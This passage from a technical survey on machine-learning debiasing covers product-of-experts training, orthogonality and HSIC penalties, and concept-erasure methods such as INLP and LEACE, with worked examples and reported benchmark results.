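Let p̂ be the joint prediction, softmax(log p_b + log p_m), and y the true label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the main expert's score for label k is

p̂_k − 1 if k = y, and p̂_k otherwise

Ordinary training has the same gradient with p_m in place of p̂. In product-of-experts training, the gradient on the true label's score has size 1 − p̂_y, so it depends on how well the two experts together predict that label.

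Suppose there are two labels and an untrained main expert gives each a probability of 0.5. In ordinary training, the gradient on the true label's score would have a magnitude of 0.5 on every example. With a bias expert added, the joint probability of each label equals the bias expert's probability, because the main expert favors neither label. The gradient therefore shrinks to 0.1 when the bias expert gives the true label 0.9, grows to 0.9 when it gives the true label 0.1, and stays at 0.5 when it is undecided.

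If the shortcut is right nine times in ten, then in every ten examples, nine each push the main expert towards the shortcut with a strength of 0.1, and one pushes it away with a strength of 0.9. These cancel, so the main expert gets no net push towards the shortcut.

Because of the smaller gradients, the main expert learns less from examples that the bias expert already handles. Clark and colleagues point out that this reduces the effective amount of training data. In their experiments with BERT, accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.2 to 83.0 per cent.

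### When the main expert depends only on the other evidence

Let b be the shortcut and s the rest of the evidence in the input. By Bayes' rule,

p(y | b, s) ∝ p(y | s) · p(b | y, s)

If b and s are independent given Y, the last factor is just p(b | y), which is proportional to p(y | b)/p(y). Therefore

p(y | b, s) ∝ p(y | s) · p(y | b) / p(y)

Training fits the product of p_b and p_m to the left-hand side. As Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, note, the best possible main expert is then

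p_m ∝ p(y | b, s) / p_b

If the bias expert outputs exactly p(y | b), the main expert is left with p(y | s)/p(y), which does not contain b. When the labels are equally common, the main expert is the best predictor of y from s. Otherwise, it also loses information about how common each label is. Clark and colleagues accept this loss because their labels are mostly balanced or because they want to remove that information too.

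An ideal main expert therefore does not use b, and its output is independent of b given Y. The derivation does not constrain the internal representation Z, which may still fully encode b. It also assumes unlimited data and a main expert flexible enough to reach the optimum.

### A worked example with good and bad bias experts

Suppose the target has two equally common values. The shortcut b matches it 90 per cent of the time, the other evidence s matches it 80 per cent of the time, and the two are independent given the target. Let b and s be +1 or −1 according to the value they indicate. Their contributions to the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two values' probabilities, then add up. The shortcut contributes ln(0.9/0.1)b = 2.20b and the other evidence ln(0.8/0.2)s = 1.39s, so the correct joint prediction has log-odds of 2.20b + 1.39s. The main expert learns whatever part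 of this sum the bias expert does not supply.

| Bias expert's confidence in b | Its log-odds | What the main expert learns | Main expert's accuracy on similar data | Accuracy where b is random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias expert | 0 | 2.20b + 1.39s | 90% | 50% |
| 90% (calibrated) | 2.20b | 1.39s | 80% | 80% |
| 80% (underconfident) | 1.39b | 0.81b + 1.39s | 80% | 80% |
| 99% (overconfident) | 4.60b | −2.40b + 1.39s | 10% | 50% |

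When the bias expert is calibrated, meaning its confidence matches its accuracy, the method works as derived. When it is overconfident, the main expert learns a reversed bias. This offsets the overconfidence during training, but once the bias expert is dropped, −2.40b outweighs 1.39s and the main expert always predicts the opposite of the shortcut.

The underconfident case is harder to notice because the main expert's decisions always follow s, so its accuracy is the same as in the calibrated case. But the expert still uses b. It gives its chosen label a probability of 0.90 when b agrees with s and 0.64 when b disagrees. This would matter for a model whose scores are used without being turned into decisions.

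In this example, decisions follow s as long as the bias expert's confidence lies between about 69 and 97 per cent. Xiong and colleagues prove more generally that once the calibration error exceeds a threshold, a larger error makes the debiased model agree less often with the ideal one. They find that commonly used bias experts are poorly calibrated on MNLI and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. They therefore recalibrate the bias expert before training the main model, for example by dividing its scores by a single fitted number, and report better accuracy on test sets where the shortcut fails.

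### When the shortcut and the other evidence are dependent

If b and s are dependent given Y, even a perfectly calibrated bias expert supplies the wrong amount of evidence. The main expert must then learn the correction factor p(b | y, s)/p(b | y), which depends on b.

Suppose b and s are noisy measurements of the same number, with errors of equal size and correlation ρ. *Predicting Only from Selected Evidence* (2026) shows that multiplying an expert based on b by one based on s counts their shared evidence twice, and that raising both to the power 1/(1 + ρ) corrects this. For ρ = 0.5, each expert should keep two thirds of its weight. A frozen bias expert keeps all of its weight, so the main expert must learn to subtract a third of the bias expert's evidence, and it will continue to do so after the bias expert is dropped.

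Clark and colleagues produced this failure in an experiment. They added a token to the start of each MNLI hypothesis. In 80 per cent of examples, the token matched the label 90 per cent of the time, and in the rest it was random. A second token, at the end of the hypothesis, marked which kind of example it was, but the bias expert received only the first. The main expert could therefore detect when the bias expert was unreliable, and it learned to cancel the bias expert's prediction in those cases. When the first token was random, the main expert assigned an average probability of 22.5 per cent to the label that token indicated, whereas an unbiased model would assign 33 per cent. Its accuracy on test data with random tokens was 71.9 per cent, compared with 63.2 for ordinary training and 78.9 for a model trained on random tokens. In a version without this dependence, the product of experts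 reached 76.3 per cent.

Their remedy, the learned mixin, changes the joint prediction to softmax(log p_m + g(x)·log p_b), where g is a learned, non-negative weight. The model can then set g to zero where the bias expert is unreliable, and accuracy rose to 75.8 per cent. But training can also set g to zero everywhere and let the main expert learn the shortcut itself. On a question-answering task the average g was only 0.13, so Clark and colleagues added a penalty that forces the model to use the bias expert. They chose the penalty's strength on the test set, so results with it are somewhat optimistic.

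### Debiased focal loss and confidence regularisation

Related methods use the bias expert without multiplying probabilities. Debiased focal loss, from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, weights each example by how badly the bias expert does on it:

loss = −(1 − p_b(y))^γ · log p_m(y)

Setting γ to zero gives ordinary training, and larger values reduce the weight of examples that the bias expert gets right. In the worked example, γ = 1 gives a weight of 0.1 to each of the nine examples where the shortcut is right and 0.9 to the one where it is wrong, so the two groups balance exactly. The default, γ = 2, changes these weights to 0.01 and 0.81. The shortcut is then wrong in 90 per cent of the reweighted data, and the main expert would learn to reverse it. Bias experts for language tasks are usually less confident, so the overcorrection may be milder in practice.

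Reweighting also requires examples on which the bias expert fails. In another test by Clark and colleagues, the added token almost never matched the label, so it ruled out one of the three labels but did not distinguish between the other two. The bias expert gave the true label a probability of about 50 per cent on nearly every example, which made the weights almost uniform. When the tokens were random, reweighting reached 70.4 per cent accuracy, while the product of experts, which uses the bias expert's probability for every label, reached 77.3 per cent.

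Some papers use the name "product of experts" loosely. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) reduces the weight of every example on which the bias model is confident, even if the bias model is wrong. Agreement with the bias model fell only from 49.9 to 45.0 per cent.

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, proposed confidence regularisation to avoid losing accuracy on ordinary data. It has three steps:

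1. Train a teacher model in the ordinary way, and a bias expert separately.
2. For each training example, raise the teacher's probabilities to the power 1 − p_b(y) and rescale them to sum to one.
3. Train a new model of the same architecture to reproduce these softened probabilities.

If the teacher gives a label 95 per cent probability and the bias expert gives the true label 90 per cent, the new model's target for the teacher's label is 57 per cent. That label is still the most probable, so the new model still learns from biased examples but becomes less certain on them. With BERT, this raised accuracy from 61.1 to 69.1 per cent on HANS, a test set in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, whether or not the hypothesis follows. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84.3 per cent. A product of experts reached 69.2 per cent on HANS in the same comparison.

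### The output can switch to another shortcut

In the derivation, s is everything except b, so it includes any shortcut that the bias expert does not cover. *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* (Ravichander, Stacey and Rei, 2023) tests this case on six artificial tasks. Each task had two shortcuts, independent of each other and of the feature that determined the label. The bias expert covered only one of the shortcuts. The paper measures how often the model's prediction followed each shortcut, where 0.5 means that the shortcut had no influence.

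The targeted shortcut's influence was between 0.85 and 0.99 under ordinary training, and the product of experts lowered all six values to between 0.48 and 0.50. This is good evidence that the method can stop a model from using a known shortcut when the independence assumption holds. But the influence of the other, hidden shortcut rose on every task. On a task about synonyms and antonyms, it went from 0.75 to 1.00, so the model followed the hidden shortcut every time. Presumably the targeted shortcut had been easier to learn, and once the bias expert supplied it, the hidden one became the easiest way to lower the loss.

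Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found something similar on real data. Training with a bias expert that saw only the hypothesis improved accuracy on examples where hypothesis-only guessing fails, but not on HANS, where accuracy was 60.4 per cent compared with 61.9 for ordinary training. Multiplying in a second bias expert, based on word overlap and similar features, raised HANS accuracy to 68.0 per cent and kept most of the gain on the other examples. So the developer has to know each shortcut, or at least have a bias expert that learns it.

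### Debiased models encode the shortcut more accessibly

Mendelson and Belinkov probed the representations of these debiased models. They trained BERT on two inference datasets and on FEVER, with five random seeds for each method. They then froze the representations and trained linear probes to predict from them whether an example contained the shortcut. Their main measure was compression, which is higher when the shortcut is easier to extract. They also measured the models' accuracy on the HANS pairs in which the hypothesis does not follow from the premise, such as the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" with the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor".

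The table gives their results for word overlap on MNLI. Some bias experts used hand-written word-overlap features, others were a small version of BERT, and the one for confidence regularisation was a full-sized BERT trained on little data.

| Training method | Compression | Probe accuracy (%) | HANS accuracy, non-entailed pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 88.8 | 38.9 |
| Product of experts, small BERT, frozen | 3.6 | 90.9 | 63.5 |
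| Product of experts, overlap features, joint | 4.0 | 91.7 | 65.3 |
| Product of experts, small BERT, joint | 4.2 | 92.0 | 73.1 |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 92.3 | 53.2 |
| Debiased focal loss, small BERT, frozen | 4.8 | 93.6 | 75.3 |
| Debiased focal loss, small BERT, joint | 4.9 | 93.0 | 74.0 |

Every method made the predictions more robust and the shortcut easier to extract. With focal loss, raising γ from 1 to 4 made the shortcut progressively easier to extract. For most of nine other linguistic properties, average compression was close to its value after ordinary fine-tuning, so the representations did not become more informative in general.

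The HANS column counts only pairs on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. A model that had learned to reverse the shortcut would also score well, so the column does not show that the debiased models ignore word overlap. The improvements on the whole of HANS are better evidence, because a model that reversed the shortcut, even partly, would lose accuracy on the pairs in which the hypothesis follows from the premise.

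The pattern is weaker for other data. On FEVER, where the shortcut was the presence of negative words, compression rose from 2.97 to 3.31 with the strongest focal-loss model, but only to 3.00 with a product of experts, which is within the variation between seeds. On SNLI, the other inference dataset, two methods lowered the compression for word overlap from 4.6 to 4.2 and 4.1, while still improving accuracy on HANS. Mendelson and Belinkov correlated robustness with compression across methods and found a positive relationship in six of seven cases, but each correlation rests on only six to eight models and none is statistically significant by itself. There is good evidence that debiasing often makes a shortcut more accessible, but much weaker evidence that greater robustness generally goes with greater accessibility.

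Later studies replicated the main result. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports a compression for word overlap of 3.29 after ordinary training of BERT on MNLI, 3.68 with a product of experts and 4.34 with confidence regularisation. For negative words, the product of experts made almost no difference (2.44 and 2.47). *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) reports an increase from 3.5 to 4.2 for word overlap in RoBERTa-large, a bigger and better-trained variant of BERT.

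### Why the shortcut becomes easier to read

One explanation is that a model must detect a shortcut to correct for it. In the worked example, a main expert that has learned 0.81b or −2.40b has to compute b, so its representation encodes b. The same is true when b and s are dependent. This is consistent with the rise in compression with γ, since a larger γ can push the main expert towards reversing the shortcut. If this explanation is right, calibrating the bias expert better should make the shortcut less accessible, which would test the explanation directly.

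Joshi and colleagues give another explanation, which is that some shortcuts are necessary for the task but not sufficient. Nobody can tell whether a sentence containing "not" contradicts another without noticing that word, and changing the overlapping words in a pair often changes the correct answer. A model that stops treating such a feature as decisive still has to combine it with the rest of the sentence, and a probe can read it from the combination. Other shortcuts, such as stray punctuation, are irrelevant to the task, and a good model could drop them.

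The experiments used sequences of ten symbols. In one task, the label depended only on whether the first two symbols were identical, and the presence of the symbol 2 was an irrelevant shortcut. As its correlation with the label weakened, the presence of 2 became harder to extract from the trained network. In the other task, the presence of 2 reversed the correct label, and it remained easy to extract even when it was uncorrelated with the label.

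They then added "!!" to MNLI hypotheses as an irrelevant shortcut for one of the labels. Compression was 47.6 after ordinary training, 42.9 with a product of experts and 48.5 with debiased focal loss. Discarding training examples until the punctuation no longer predicted the label reduced compression to 10.2. So the distinction between necessary and irrelevant features helps explain the increase for word overlap, but a product of experts reduced compression only a little even when the feature was irrelevant to the task. A probe could still detect the punctuation with 99.9 per cent accuracy.

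Defenders of the method can reply that it was only meant to change predictions. He, Zha and Wang wrote in 2019 that they were correcting the relation between a feature and the label, not the representation, because removing the feature could destroy information the task needs. A comparison by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues gives some support to this concern. On SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, accuracy was 68.9 per cent with ordinary training, 66.3 per cent with an earlier adversarial method that tried to remove hypothesis-only information, and 73.7 per cent with a product of experts. Mendelson and Belinkov themselves accept that easier extraction is not necessarily bad.

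Work on medical images also shows that a model's predictions can be corrected without changing its representation. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), a network had learned to detect a collapsed lung from the chest drain used to treat it. On images where this shortcut was misleading, the network scored 0.23 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Recalibrating its outputs to remove the difference in disease frequency between images with and without a drain raised the score to 0.73, so the network had also encoded real signs of the disease.

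The reply applies only to the head trained with the bias expert. A new head trained on the same vectors could pick up the shortcut again, often more easily than after ordinary training. Lyu and colleagues therefore add a loss that acts directly on the vectors, pulling together examples that share a label but differ in the shortcut and pushing apart examples that share the shortcut but differ in label. This lowered the compression for word overlap from 3.29 to 2.79, but a linear probe could still detect the overlap with 85.4 per cent accuracy.

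## Orthogonality and decorrelation penalties: separate directions are not independent variables

A third family of methods gives the nuisance its own part of the model, either a head or a block of features, and adds a penalty to keep that part separate from the rest. Developers discard the nuisance part after training. *ODIN*, for instance, penalises overlap between the weights of its quality and length heads. Papers describe such penalties as making the two parts orthogonal, disentangled or independent, but they use these words for four different constraints. In the table, w₁ and w₂ are the weight vectors of the kept head and the nuisance head, which both take the features z as input.

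| Constraint | What the penalty computes | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal weight vectors | The dot product w₁·w₂, from the weights alone | Any correlation between the features that the heads read |
| Orthogonal feature blocks | The dot product or cosine between two blocks of features | Copies of the same variable in different coordinates |
| Uncorrelated outputs | The covariance of the two outputs over a batch of data | Any dependence that does not follow a straight line |
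| Statistical independence | A kernel measure over all pairs of examples in a batch | Nothing if the true value is exactly zero; in practice, whatever the kernel and the batch miss |

Orthogonal vectors can encode statistically dependent variables, because orthogonality describes the angle between the vectors, not which values occur together in the data. Recent papers still treat orthogonality as a way to achieve independence. For example, *Privacy-Preserving Text Sanitization for Distributed Agents Collaboration via Disentangled Representations* (2026) penalises the squared cosine between a vector for a text's content and a vector for its author's style, and argues that this promotes statistical independence.

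### Orthogonal weights with correlated outputs

The kept head returns w₁·z and the nuisance head returns w₂·z. If S is the covariance matrix of the features, with entries S_ij = Cov(z_i, z_j), then multiplying out the two sums gives

Cov(w₁·z, w₂·z) = w₁ᵀSw₂

A penalty on the weights drives w₁ᵀw₂ to zero instead, which ignores S. Suppose there are two features, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Let w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1). The weights are orthogonal, so the penalty is already zero, but each head simply returns one of the features:

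w₁ᵀSw₂ = (1, 0)·(0.8, 1) = 0.8

The outputs therefore have a correlation of 0.8, and the discarded head's output explains 64 per cent of the variance in the kept head's output. To make the outputs uncorrelated without changing w₂, the kept head would need weights proportional to (1, −0.8), which subtract the part of the first feature that the second predicts. The cosine between those weights and w₂ is −0.62, so an orthogonality penalty would push the kept head away from this solution.

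Other orthogonal weights do give uncorrelated outputs on the same features. With w₁ = (1, 1) and w₂ = (1, −1), the heads return the sum and the difference of the two features, which have zero covariance because the features have equal variance. Knowing that two weight vectors are orthogonal is therefore not enough to tell whether their outputs are correlated without also knowing S.

A penalty on the weights also has no direct effect on the encoder, because its gradient with respect to the encoder's parameters is zero. If both features encode response length, only another term in the loss can change that.

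### What whitening repairs

Whitening centres the features, scales them to unit variance and removes their correlations, so that their covariance matrix becomes the identity (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026, *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*). The output covariance is then w₁ᵀw₂, so orthogonal weights on whitened features always give uncorrelated outputs. In the example, the whitened features are the sum and the difference of the original two, each divided by its standard deviation. Scaling alone isn't enough, since the original features already had unit variance.

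Holstege and colleagues used whitening for a related purpose. They show that regularised linear classifiers favour directions in which the features vary most, and argue that spurious features tend to lie in those directions. Whitening removes this preference and made their linear classifiers more robust on standard tests. But when there are many features relative to the number of examples, some estimated variances are close to zero, and dividing by their square roots greatly inflates uninformative coordinates. To prevent this, they adjust the estimated variances before whitening.

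The repair also works only on data with the same covariance. Suppose a developer whitens the example's features and applies heads with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) to the results. The heads' outputs are uncorrelated at first. If the correlation between the original features then falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the outputs have a correlation of −0.5, even though the weights and the whitening are unchanged.

If the features have a joint normal distribution, removing correlation between linear outputs removes all dependence between them. Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2019) prove in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* that two linear outputs of such features are independent exactly when w₁ᵀSw₂ = 0. But ordinary training doesn't ensure that a network's features are normal.

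*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) gives a counterexample with points spread uniformly over a sphere. Their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variances, so whitening would only rescale them, and two heads that each read a different coordinate have orthogonal weights. But on a sphere of radius 1, if one output is 1, the other must be 0, while if the first is 0, the second can be anything from −1 to 1. The outputs are therefore dependent despite their orthogonal weights, and whitening does not change that.

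### Kernel penalties such as HSIC

Kernel measures can detect dependence of any shape. A common choice is the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). For n examples with representations u and nuisance values v, a standard estimate is

HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n²

K contains the similarity between every pair of representations, L contains the similarity between every pair of nuisance values, and H subtracts averages. HSIC is large when examples with similar nuisance values also have similar representations.

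If the kernel, the function that measures similarity, is the ordinary dot product, HSIC equals the sum of the squared covariances between u and v, so it misses any dependence that covariance misses. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) uses this linear version in a baseline because it avoids storing a comparison for every pair of examples, and acknowledges that it controls only linear dependence. With a Gaussian kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²) for two values a distance d apart, HSIC is zero exactly when u and v are independent. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that this kernel in effect maps both variables into an infinite-dimensional space and measures their covariance there.

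This guarantee applies to the true value of HSIC, and a small estimate can be misleading. *Kernel Dependence Regularizers and Gaussian Processes with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) warns that the estimate depends strongly on the choice of kernel and the units of measurement. In the earlier example, where the score is the square of the length, a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 gives an HSIC of 0.014. With σ = 10 it gives about 0.00000004, although length still completely determines the score. A penalty with the wider kernel would barely affect training unless the developer gave it a very large weight.

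Bahng and colleagues used HSIC in a train-then-discard design that needs no nuisance labels. They discourage an image classifier from relying on texture by training a second network that processes only small patches and so learns mainly texture. The classifier is trained to minimise its task loss plus the HSIC between the two networks' outputs. The second network is trained on the same task but to increase the HSIC, which exposes whatever the classifier still shares with it. In a small test on artificial data where the bias perfectly predicted the label, this method raised accuracy on unbiased data from 55 to 89 per cent. The gain is evidence that the classifier relies less on the bias, but its features may still encode it.

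*FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) assigns each coordinate of the representation to either a Fair Space or a Sensitive Space. Training lowers the HSIC between the Fair Space and the nuisance and raises it for the Sensitive Space. The classifier uses only the Fair Space. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, the task was to predict whether a face was labelled "attractive", and the nuisance was gender. The difference between women and men in the rate of positive predictions fell from 52.8 to 18.3 percentage points, while average precision, a measure of accuracy, fell from 84.5 to 80.4 per cent. Applying the HSIC penalty to the whole representation, without a separate space for gender, reduced the difference only to 26.6 points.

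They then trained linear and nonlinear probes to predict the nuisance from the classifier's input. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent, before and after applying the method. The tasks were to predict income (with gender as the nuisance), age from photographs (race) and reoffending (gender and age combined).

| Task | Guessing | Linear probe, before | Linear probe, after | Nonlinear probe, before | Nonlinear probe, after |
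|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 50 | 71.7 | 60.5 | 79.1 | 78.5 |
| Age | 33 | 69.4 | 48.9 | 68.2 | 60.6 |
| Reoffending | 25 | 45.1 | 25.3 | 48.5 | 35.2 |

On the reoffending data, a linear probe does no better than guessing, but a nonlinear one still recovers part of the nuisance. On the income data, the nonlinear probe recovers nearly as much as it does without the method. Nonlinear dependence remained even though training used a Gaussian kernel, which can in principle detect it. This is probably because training also has to reduce the task loss, so the penalty never reaches zero. Shkabrii and colleagues say that the method reduces dependence but does not remove the attribute entirely. Their theorem bounds only the difference between the groups' average outputs, and only for a linear head. With a nonlinear head on the photographs, the groups' rates of positive predictions differed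 by 23.1 points, more than with the linear head but less than half of the 53.7 points without the method.

### Private and shared feature blocks

Separate feature blocks have a longer history in domain adaptation. Bousmalis, Trigeorgis and colleagues (2016), in *Domain Separation Networks*, trained one encoder to capture what two image domains share and a private encoder for each domain to capture the rest. A decoder had to rebuild each image from the sum of its shared and private vectors, and the classifier read only the shared vector. To keep the blocks apart, they added the penalty

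‖H_cᵀH_p‖²

for each domain. The rows of H_c are the shared vectors of a batch of images, and the rows of H_p are their private vectors. The penalty multiplies every shared feature by every private feature, sums each product over the images, and adds up the squares of these sums. If the features have mean zero, this is a penalty on the covariances between the blocks, and it leaves nonlinear dependence alone.

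Bousmalis and colleagues say the penalty encourages independence, but they evaluated the design by its accuracy in the new domain. When they trained on house numbers and tested on handwritten digits, accuracy was 82.7 per cent, compared with 70.7 for adversarial training alone. This shows that the whole design improved accuracy, but it doesn't show that the blocks were independent. *Unsupervised Multi-Target Domain Adaptation* (2018) soon objected that the orthogonality constraint might be too weak to stop the blocks from holding the same information.

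Penalties on the cosine between blocks are weaker still. If one block is (a, 0) and the other is (0, a), their dot product is zero for every input, yet the value of a can be recovered exactly from either block. The penalty from *Domain Separation Networks* would penalize this duplication, because it also compares the first feature of one block with the second feature of the other.

Burns, Sarna and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement without Autoencoding*, point out that blocks can satisfy a cosine penalty even when they are rotations of each other, and they found such solutions in practice. They trained a network without class labels on images of a handwritten digit over a photograph, hoping that one block would capture the digit and the other the background. With a small penalty, classifiers identified the digit with 76.6 per cent accuracy from one block and 73.2 per cent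 from the other, where guessing gives 10 per cent. Shuffling the coordinates of one block before computing the penalty made it harder for rotated copies to satisfy it, but with a larger penalty the two accuracies were still 88.0 and 82.2 per cent. In a supervised version, classifiers identified the digit from the background block with only 11.7 per cent accuracy, so the network was able to separate the two factors, but the orthogonality penalty did not make it do so.

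Current methods have similar problems. In *Aligned, yet distinct*, Vo, Martínez-García and colleagues (2026) trained several methods, some with explicit orthogonality penalties, to separate what images and captions share from what is private to each. With 64-dimensional blocks, all the earlier methods left texture, a shared attribute, predictable from the captions' private block with over 90 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 10 per cent. Their own method lowered this to at most 46 per cent by first reconstructing as much as possible from the shared block. Leakage generally grew with block size, which suggests that spare capacity lets a network store the same variable twice.

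### Moving a nuisance out of the class directions

Separation can still help without independence. Kirti and Zylberberg (2026), in *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces*, trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, to sort microscope images of blood cells into eight types. They tested it on images with 11 kinds of corruption, including blur, at five severities each. Their penalty takes the covariance of the features into account:

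penalty = trace(ΦᵀWΦ)

Each column of Φ is the average feature vector of one class, multiplied by the class's frequency, and W is the covariance of the features among images of the same class (the within-class covariance). The penalty therefore sums the within-class variation along the class directions. It counts all of this variation as nuisance, so it needs no nuisance labels, and it doesn't restrict how the nuisance varies in any other direction.

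Averaged over the corruptions and severities, accuracy rose from 57.9 per cent with ordinary weight decay to 61.0 per cent with the added penalty. Accuracy on clean images was almost unchanged, at 97.8 and 97.4 per cent respectively. A different penalty, which made the class directions orthogonal to one another, did not help, giving 57.3 per cent on corrupted images.

Kirti and Zylberberg then subtracted each clean image's feature vector from that of its corrupted version to see how the corruption had moved it. Without their penalty, 61.0 per cent of the variance in these differences lay in the directions spanned by the class averages, compared with 16.3 per cent when the penalty was used. With the penalty, the corruption still changed the features, but mostly in directions that mattered less for telling the classes apart.

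This also made the corruption easier to remove. The ten main directions of the differences were estimated on validation images. Deleting them from the test images' vectors, without retraining the final classifier, raised accuracy on corrupted images from 60.9 to 69.3 per cent. The same procedure lowered accuracy in the networks trained without the penalty.

The angle between the nuisance and the class signal explains the difference. Suppose two classes differ along a unit vector c, the head reads the features along c, and the nuisance moves them along a unit vector d at an angle θ to c. Deleting d removes the nuisance's effect, but it also removes the part of the class difference that lies along d. The head then retains

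1 − (c·d)² = sin²θ

of the original class difference. At 90 degrees it keeps all of it, and at 30 degrees only a quarter. With eight classes, the averages span at most eight dimensions, so deleting ten directions that overlap with them can destroy most of the class signal. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) reports a related effect in a numerical example, where an intervention on one feature disturbed a model's output less when the features were less aligned.

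Until the component along d is deleted, a probe can still read the nuisance from it, however well training has separated the nuisance from the class signal. Dropping the nuisance head doesn't delete that component. The separation only means that deleting it later would remove less of the class signal.

The blood-cell result comes from one architecture and three training runs per setting. The validation images had the same kinds of corruption as the test images, and the directions were largely specific to each kind, so a developer would need examples of a corruption to remove its effect. In the network trained with the penalty, deleting ten directions also left more than a tenth of the corruption's variance in the representation, because capturing 90 per cent of that variance took 33 directions.

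## Concept erasure: deleting the directions that a nuisance classifier uses

Concept erasure deletes directions from the vectors that a trained encoder produces. In its simplest form, a developer trains a linear classifier to predict the nuisance from the frozen vectors, removes the component of each vector that the classifier uses, and then discards the classifier. Because the edit is a fixed formula, researchers can prove more about its result than about an adversarially trained network. The best-known proofs cover only linear predictors of the nuisance, and later methods try to extend the protection to nonlinear ones.

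### Projecting out one classifier, then many

A linear classifier with weights w bases its decision on w·z alone. The simplest eraser replaces each vector z with

z′ = z − w(w·z)/‖w‖²

Then w·z′ = 0 for every input, so this classifier returns the same output for all of them. A new classifier trained on the edited vectors often still does better than chance, because w may not point in the direction in which the groups differ.

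For example, suppose that two equally common groups are normally distributed over two features. Within each group, both features have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The group means differ by 1 in the first feature and are equal in the second. The best linear classifier has weights w = (1, −0.8). It uses the second feature to cancel variation in the first that is unrelated to the group, and it is right 80 per cent of the time. Projecting out w leaves the group means 0.62 apart in the direction (0.8, 1), and a new classifier is right 59 per cent of the time.

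Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeated the step. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier, projects its direction out of all the vectors, and repeats both steps on the result until no new classifier is more accurate than always guessing the most common group. In the example, the second round deletes the only remaining dimension, so both features are lost, even though the second had the same distribution in both groups.

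One test of INLP used GloVe, a set of word vectors learned from which words occur together, and thousands of words with strong male or female associations. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender had fallen from 100 to 49.3 per cent, but a network with one hidden layer still predicted it with 85.0 per cent accuracy. When *LEACE* used INLP to remove part-of-speech information from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, 20 rounds removed 360 dimensions, nearly half, and a linear classifier still predicted the tags better than chance.

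*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes a single projection that removes the direction δ, the difference between the group means. In the example, δ = (1, 0), so the projection deletes the first feature and keeps the second. On gendered words, one such projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it changed the words' nearest neighbours less.

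RLACE, also from 2022, finds its projection through a game. As Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, describe it, a linear classifier tries to predict the nuisance while an orthogonal projection P tries to prevent this:

max over P, min over θ: loss(θ·Pz, n)

P may delete only a fixed number of dimensions. The method resembles adversarial training, but the encoder is frozen and the adversary is linear. Finding the best adversary for a given P is a convex problem, so more training can always bring a suboptimal adversary to the optimum.

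### LEACE's theorem and formula

*LEACE* replaces this search with a closed formula, based on its theorem that linear guardedness and equal group means are equivalent. Jensen's inequality proves one direction. For the other, suppose that no linear predictor has a lower cross-entropy loss than the best constant guess, which gives each group n its frequency p_n. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights for group n must then be zero at that guess:

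p_n·E[Z] − p_n·E[Z | N = n] = 0

So each group's mean equals the overall mean. Up to sign, the expression on the left is the covariance between Z and an indicator that is 1 for members of group n and 0 otherwise. Equal means and zero covariance are therefore the same condition.

A linear edit P changes the matrix of these covariances, Σ_ZN, to PΣ_ZN, so it guards the representation exactly when PΣ_ZN = 0. With two groups, this means Pδ = 0. If RLACE may delete only one direction, it can therefore achieve perfect linear guardedness only by deleting δ. Many other edits also satisfy the condition, and *LEACE* picks the one that changes the vectors least on average:

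r(z) = z − W⁺QW(z − E[Z])

1. Subtract the overall mean from z.
2. Multiply by W, the inverse square root of the covariance matrix, which whitens the vector.
3. Apply Q, which keeps only the whitened directions that are correlated with the nuisance. For k groups there are at most k − 1 of these.
4. Undo the whitening with W⁺, the pseudo-inverse of W, and subtract the result from the original vector.

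In the example, with each feature measured from its average, this turns (z₁, z₂) into (0.8z₂, z₂). Deleting δ would set the first feature to zero, while *LEACE* sets it to the best linear prediction from the second. The mean squared change is 0.61 for *LEACE*, compared with 1.25 for deleting δ. The projection is oblique, meaning it moves points at an angle other than 90 degrees to the surviving subspace. *LEACE* proves that the same edit is the smallest under every norm that comes from an inner product.

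*LEACE* removed only 17 dimensions to erase the 18 part-of-speech tags. Its other main test used Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies labelled with gender and profession. *LEACE* was the only method that reduced linear gender classifiers to chance with a small edit. RLACE came close but was about a hundred times slower.

The edit also reduced a profession classifier's accuracy from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent, and reduced a measure of the gap between its hit rates for women and men from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the erased vectors raised its accuracy to 78.1 per cent, but also raised the gap to 0.158. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees equal group means over all professions together but not within each profession.

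### When the eraser knows the label

*LEACE* needs nuisance labels to fit the formula but not to apply it. EleutherAI, a research group whose members worked on *LEACE*, also derived the smallest edit for an eraser that knows the label of every vector it edits:

z′ = z − Σ_ZN Σ_NN⁺ (n − E[N])

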